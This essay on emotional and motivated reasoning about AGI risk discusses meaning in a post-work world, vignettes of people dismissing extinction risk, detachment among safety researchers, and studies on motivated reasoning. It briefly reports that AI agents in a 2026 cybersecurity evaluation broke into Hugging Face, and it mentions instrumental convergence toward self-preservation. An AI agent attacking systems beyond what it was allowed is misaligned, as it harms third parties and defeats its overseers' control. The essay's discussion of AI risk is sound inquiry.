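In the second half of Alex's dilemma, AGI cures aging and everyone benefits, but nobody needs Alex. One commenter thought Ivanov had missed this and answered the football example with a parable. People in a closed room find meaning in painting pictures and selling them to the outside world. Through a glass wall, they watch robots that paint better, faster and cheaper all the time. The painters can't plan as far ahead, because nobody may want their current pictures by the time they finish. Their work also becomes inferior, so that even they would rather look at the robots' pictures.

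Another reader replied that ordinary people who could never afford a painting can now have one made to their wishes. Painters can still paint for pleasure, just as the reader plays basketball with no hope of reaching the NBA. Chess and Go tournaments continue although machines play better. This is a good answer for amateurs. But the reader conceded that an NBA player replaced by robots might well give up the game, and Alex's position is like that player's. The reply also depends on people who lose their jobs having an income, which the reader hoped for but didn't think was guaranteed.

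Harvey Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* is entirely about this second fear. Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, has a fit of dread about once a week at the thought that everyone may lose their job. He asks whether a world in which machines meet all important human needs would be worse for people overall. He told a commenter that he was deliberately addressing this best case.

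Lederman first considers discovery. Only one explorer can be the first to reach a place, so if machines make all the discoveries, people can no longer devote their lives to making them. He was brought up to prize discovery and would like this to count as an irreparable loss, but he decides that it doesn't. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because what mattered was the suffering he relieved.

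Useful work is a harder case, since Lederman thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself. He accepts that its end would be a real loss, but denies that this would outweigh everything gained. He argues that most jobs are bad, and that it would be strangely narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it leaves you no chance to be a hero. This applies to Alex, because if AGI cures aging, the people he wanted to help get what he wanted for them, and he loses only his own part in it.

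That loss can still hurt. Lederman compares it to the gradual loss of the dialects in Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. The dialects have separate words for chestnuts at each stage of preparation, and near one village, every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Old people grieve that the young no longer speak the dialects, but they don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. In the same way, someone can grieve the loss of work that was needed without believing that the world is worse without it.

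Lederman thinks plenty would remain, including love, friendship, art and shaping one's character. People could also take up what the philosopher Bernard Suits called games and Lederman calls artificial projects, "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles" such as running a marathon. Ivanov's football match is an example, so Lederman's argument does offer something to a person nobody needs.

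His practical advice carries over less well to a world where machines do all the work. Alex's friendship with his brother would be worth just as much there, but Alex's volunteering would lose its point if machines housed the homeless, and the cancer patients would lose the meaning they found in relieving pain if there were no pain left. Ivanov looks for meaning in present suffering because it matters even if everyone is about to die, but a good enough future would remove that suffering. His argument is therefore a much better answer to the fear that everything will end than to the fear of being superfluous.

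One of Lederman's readers doubted that games could replace work as a source of meaning, saying that most people need goals beyond games. Lederman replied that academics like himself are, if anything, unusually dependent on work for meaning. Another reader, retired for more than four years, was happily watching films and playing video games without looking for meaning. Retirement is only a partial test of life without work, since retired people can look back on decades of work that was needed.

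Lederman mainly dreads losing the sense that he has a small part in large human projects such as the growth of knowledge. He feels this now because he understands enough of what the leading figures are doing. He fears that a superintelligence's projects would be as alien to him as ours are to a cockroach. Even an absorbing game of football wouldn't restore his sense of taking part. He still thinks such a world could be far better than this one, but he expects his fits of dread to continue because arguments do little to change long-held habits.

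## Denial, motivated reasoning and detachment

Alex despairs because he believes AGI is near, but many people hear the same arguments and are not convinced. In *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, Ivanov describes emotional reasons why they might not be, leaving aside the rational ones. He finds the subject so complex that he can sometimes hardly tell who is right, and he thinks people often rely on preference and emotion instead.

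### Five ways to dismiss the danger

The characters are invented, and the Joep among them is a fictional scientist, not Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI.

Alan manages a language-model project at a technology giant. He expects the work to bring him a better career than any of his friends have, the house his wife dreams of, and his daughter's choice of university. The idea of extinction threatens all this, so he avoids it and tells himself that the technology will benefit everyone. When a journalist at a conference asks him about existential risk, he talks about cybersecurity and testing, partly because he has his company's PR department to think of. Self-interest shapes his beliefs, but because of the PR department he would have given much the same answer even if he had been terrified.

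Joep is a respected machine learning scientist whose mother showed him no affection. As a child he coped by telling himself that everything was good, and he still deals with fear by trying to convince himself that its cause doesn't exist. When a journalist's question annoys him, he calls believers in AI risk "fear-mongering Luddites" and mentions his team's six months of security testing and a prediction by Yudkowsky that proved false. Afterwards he is still angry and keeps repeating his arguments in his head.

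Ada, a young AI ethics researcher, speaks after both men. Their confidence makes her afraid of looking foolish, so she skips her slides on existential risk and offers the audience optimism instead. She feels slightly dishonest, and to feel better she tries to convince herself that the experts know more than she does. Deferring to experts can be reasonable, as it partly was for Francesca, but Ada is deferring to one man who could not have said anything else in public and another who was trying to calm himself. Her talk then gives the audience a third reassuring opinion, based mostly on the first two. Seth Herd, a former cognitive neuroscientist who now works on alignment, discusses this kind of double counting in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026). People who base their opinions on one another's end up agreeing more than their separate evidence would justify,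 and then treat the agreement as further evidence.

In the story, Dario co-hosts a podcast with Claude, who is worried about AGI. Dario thinks AGI is far off and can't imagine how it would threaten humanity. He asks for concrete scenarios and gets general principles, such as that people would be to AGI what chimpanzees are to people. Claude replies that a danger can be real even if nobody can picture it. Ivanov later admitted to Meindertsma that he can't picture it either, so people can believe in the danger without being able to picture it. Dario also says that high confidence in doom is speculative and that alignment research is making progress. Those are rational arguments, and nothing in the story refutes them.

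Claude would have better material today. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

Eli, a software developer, reads a Twitter thread by an emotional doomer who has no doubts. It reminds him of climate activists, who in his view annoy people and poison thoughtful discussion of a real problem. He thinks AI alarmists likewise make it harder to discuss misinformation or the concentration of power in AI companies. When he listens to the podcast, Claude seems smart but terrified, so Eli classes him with the "anxious Luddites" and doesn't take his arguments very seriously.

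### What kind of mistake is it?

One commenter saw most of the five cases as motivated reasoning, which means judging a claim by how much you want it to be true. Alan was the obvious example. The commenter wasn't sure about Joep, and thought Dario's problem was instead that he hadn't thought hard enough about the issue. To the commenter, Eli's dislike of doomers seemed the most important of the five, because it feels bad to agree with people you dislike.

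A second commenter attributed Joep's reaction to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas. Believing in the danger frightens him, and he doesn't want to be frightened, so he drops the belief. The same commenter thought Dario was relying on the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely an event is by how easily similar events come to mind. An AI catastrophe seems unlikely under this heuristic because nobody remembers one.

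The two explanations of Joep's denial are largely compatible, since the discomfort of dissonance can motivate his reasoning. The difference between Joep and Dario matters more in practice, because a vivid scenario might persuade Dario but would probably frighten Joep into denying the danger more firmly.

Vividness can also backfire by reminding people of science fiction. A third commenter found the arguments for doom fairly convincing and had no coherent reply to them, but the conclusion "just sounded silly" because of that association. The commenter thought an obviously fictional picture was often worse than none, and now avoids such imagery when talking about AI.

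Some people may not know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. They might be avoiding the subject, as Joep does, or might never have had a reason to look into it.

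Field's results give Alan's story only weak support. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The small gap between industry and academia depends on only about 18 industry respondents. Simple self-interest also would not explain why the industry group was the least inclined to agree that safety work slows progress and wastes time.

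### Believing it without feeling it

Ivanov's dialogue with Meindertsma contains better evidence of denial than his vignettes do, because real people describe their own motives. Ivanov's mother told him she wanted to believe he was wrong. Meindertsma often hears people say they would rather not look too closely at the subject because it sounds so bad. But avoiding a subject isn't the same as rejecting it, and most of the conversation is about people who accept the danger and feel little.

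Ivanov compares them with Russians before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Troops were gathering and Putin was making threats, but Ivanov's friends called it sabre-rattling, and only "weirdos" expected a war. A couple of days before it began, Ivanov started to think it was possible. He understood this "with logic, but not with my heart", and the invasion was still one of the most intense shocks of his life. The story illustrates convincingly how feelings can lag behind beliefs, but it is a poor guide to which warnings to believe, because Ivanov chose a case in which the people who expected the worst were right.

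Meindertsma thinks the AI safety field selects for this detachment. To take the risk seriously, a person has to be comfortable with strange and frightening hypotheticals. Someone who can explore them without feeling bad has the talent for compartmentalization that Dmitry lacked. The ability that helps such people take the risk seriously therefore also keeps it from affecting them emotionally. The idea is clever, but Ivanov's own interviews with newcomers show that it can't describe everyone in the field.

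Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for about seven years without feeling scared or doing any safety work, which he now regrets. Then he saw GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and began to picture how things could go wrong in his own life. He cried every few days for about two months. He compares this to the grief of someone with a fatal diagnosis, who may start with denial and takes a long time to absorb the news. He still has to distract himself to function.

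Meindertsma also sees powerlessness as a barrier to accepting AI risk. People accept a new idea easily if it fits what they already believe, and resist it if they would have to change many other beliefs. Accepting that AI may kill them seems to require action, but most people are not politicians, lobbyists or researchers, so they feel hopeless and push the idea away. Meindertsma thinks the idea is easier to accept if people can do something about it, such as campaigning for a pause. That is PauseAI's program, so he has an interest in this being true, but it fits the reports in Greenberg's survey that people's anxiety fell once they started working on the problem.

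Both men also described self-censorship on their own side. Ivanov thought superhuman AI might arrive within two years, but felt a strong incentive to tell outsiders ten years so they wouldn't think he was crazy. Meindertsma said that policy organizations asked for much less in public than their staff did in private. He thought this was reasonable for each person but disastrous for the group. If he is right, both companies and campaigners express too little worry to people like Ada.

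Ivanov is less convincing about Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, who had said that AI might be an existential threat but that people shouldn't lose sleep over it. Ivanov suspected cognitive dissonance or self-censorship, but admitted that he was speculating. Sunak's two statements are compatible, since losing sleep doesn't reduce the risk, though a failure to act would count against him.

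A reader who came to the dialogue much later, and who does outreach about AI risk, found the point about selection "genuinely insightful" but disagreed with other parts of the conversation. In this reader's experience:

- Compartmentalization can collapse within months, even after decades of emotional resilience.
- The death of one particular loved person moves people more than the death of everyone.
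- Some people accept the danger with a shrug, saying that humanity deserves it or that they have lived their life.
- Campaigners get further by admitting "I had cope too" than by telling others that they are in denial.
- Messages that offer a solution tend to oversell it, turning slightly better odds into "we can solve this".

Michelle Hutchinson's March 2026 account of her own and her friends' feelings supports the point about loved ones. She thinks the worst thing about AI risk is the loss of value for trillions of years, but her feelings are mostly about her son, who might not reach adulthood. She was shaken when a friend's spouse received a diagnosis with a 1% chance of death, and she noticed that she wasn't confident humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was as high as 99%. One friend compares his life to crossing a very high glass bridge. Mostly he looks ahead and everything is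 normal, but sometimes he looks down and the vertigo is overwhelming. Another friend expects doom soon and keeps going by telling herself "we will win". To a third, the danger felt real only when talking with someone in a similar family situation.

Hutchinson chooses some of her detachment. She wants to understand the possible futures concretely, but fears that she will break if she thinks too hard about what might happen to her son. She thinks people have a duty to improve the world but not to feel its sadness. Meindertsma, by contrast, says the field's biggest challenge is getting people to internalize the danger, or feel it as real and personal, so that they act with urgency. Internalizing it moved him to act. Hutchinson's account suggests that people can take the danger seriously while limiting how much of it they feel, so calm is not good evidence that someone is insincere.

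### Doomers have motives too

Ivanov and Meindertsma say at the outset that they are both doomers, and that two sceptics discussing doomers' delusions would probably find many. Ivanov describes some things that could bias doomers, himself included. He thinks depression and belief in doom may feed each other. He is an anxious person and suspects he would feel less urgency if he weren't. He also enjoys belonging to a group of very smart people who may be working on the world's most important problem, and says "my ego likes this".

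In *Here's the exit*, from late 2022, the LessWrong user Valentine argued that much of the site's talk about AI was a game driven by the body's fight-or-flight response, though he did not deny that AI was dangerous. In his view, if you are frightened but nothing you do in the next few minutes will affect your survival, you are hallucinating. He said the fear comes from an older pain, and that thinking about AI strategy is an addictive way to avoid feeling that pain. His remedy was to keep returning attention to the body until the urge to escape faded.

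Some readers recognized themselves and were grateful. Others said they felt nothing of the kind and still expected AGI to wipe out humanity, and several accused him of assuming that everyone's mind worked like his. One reader imagined being locked in a room with a five-digit lock and a few days before dying of thirst. Trying every combination, at one a second, would take nearly 28 hours. No single minute decides the outcome, but it makes sense to hurry. Someone answered that a pounding heart wouldn't help open the lock. That reply supports the advice to calm down, but it doesn't show that the fear came from somewhere else.

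In 2025, Valentine proposed that LessWrong pause and reconsider its focus on doom if the world still felt much the same in 2028. He suggested that many very smart people might carry a trauma from before they could speak, something like "Mommy wouldn't hold me", and express it as a belief that the world is about to end.

Ivanov gives the fictional Joep a cold mother to explain why he denies the danger of AI, and Valentine uses much the same childhood to explain why people insist the danger is real. Because this cause fits both beliefs equally well, it gives no reason to prefer either explanation, and it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

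A commenter objected that the trauma theory was too much like Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why an opponent is wrong without first showing that he is. Another remarked that the danger of building a superintelligence nobody can control doesn't depend on whether the researchers who warn about it "were held as a baby". This is right, and it also applies to Alan's and Joep's arguments. Yudkowsky's prediction failed even if Joep cites it only to calm himself.

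Sceptics' arguments also need an answer, because a sceptic could have all five of Ivanov's motives and still be right. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam.

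Meindertsma noticed that people who dismiss the risk give very different arguments: AGI is far off, it will be safe by default, or nobody will build it until it is safe. He saw many of these as "layers of cope". But people would also raise different objections if the case for doom has many steps, because they would doubt different steps. Herd describes a model by Joe Carlsmith in which six things must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, gets only a 26% chance of catastrophe. Nate Soares instead lists things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and puts the chance of doom above 90%. Whether objections look like excuses depends partly on which model one starts with.

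Motives do matter when someone asks to be believed on trust. Suppose Alan would reassure the journalist with 95% probability if AI were safe and 90% if it were dangerous. His reassurance is then only about 1.06 times as likely if AI is safe, so it is almost no evidence of safety. It isn't evidence of danger either, so Ada should have given his talk almost no weight. The same reasoning applies to a safety organization that would warn of catastrophe whether or not AI were dangerous, because its funding depends on such warnings.

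### Telling a motivated dismissal from a reasoned one

It isn't possible to tell which kind of dismissal it is from a person's conclusions alone. Herd cites a 2025 proof by the political scientist Andrew Little that covers cases where researchers don't know what people believed beforehand and can only guess at their motives from something like party membership. In those cases, for any person whose reasoning seems motivated, there is a perfectly rational person with different starting beliefs who would reach exactly the same conclusions. A scientist who dismisses AI risk out of fear can look just like one who has always thought it very unlikely.

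Varying the order in which people learn things offers a way around this. The order shouldn't affect a rational person's final belief, but a motive can distort only how people interpret evidence that comes after it. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) tested this with American ballot propositions. In the first experiment, participants learned which party's members supported a proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it, and the order made no difference. In the second, participants had to argue for or against the proposition. Stated support was about 7% higher among those arguing in favour than among those arguing against when they learned their side after seeing the information, and nearly 12% higher when they learned it before.

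If this carries over to AI risk, arguing in public may bias people more than belonging to a camp does. That would apply equally to Alan and Joep, who defend their work to journalists, and to doomers who spend their days persuading others.

People can also check a claim more carefully when its conclusion frightens them. In a 2002 experiment that Herd describes, about 50% of participants correctly looked for disconfirming evidence when the claim implied that they might die early, compared with about 15% otherwise, so fear improved their reasoning. Joep's search for flaws in the case for doom could likewise be good reasoning, but it becomes biased if he doesn't look as hard for flaws in his own team's safety testing.

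One could test him by asking him to rate the methods of several safety studies before he learns their results, then comparing his ratings with those of colleagues who know the results. He could also write down in advance what evidence would change his mind. If that evidence arrives and he asks for more without a good reason, his stated objection probably wasn't what kept him from believing.

Doomers should take the same test. Valentine meant the 2028 deadline as one, but a commenter pointed out that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an ordinary 2028 would hardly count against them. Valentine hadn't known this. A forecaster behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that the short timeline had been sincere and that their own estimate had since lengthened by about a year. This is some evidence that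 the forecaster's belief responds to facts, although they also found the longer timeline "really nice, psychologically".

Alan thinks the most informative evidence would come from people who change jobs. Researchers could ask them anonymously how likely they think catastrophe is, before they apply to an AI company or a safety organization and again a year after they start. If estimates fell among those who joined companies and rose among those who joined safety organizations, plausible causes would include motives, new colleagues and new information. The study would therefore also need to record what people had learned and which arguments had changed their minds.
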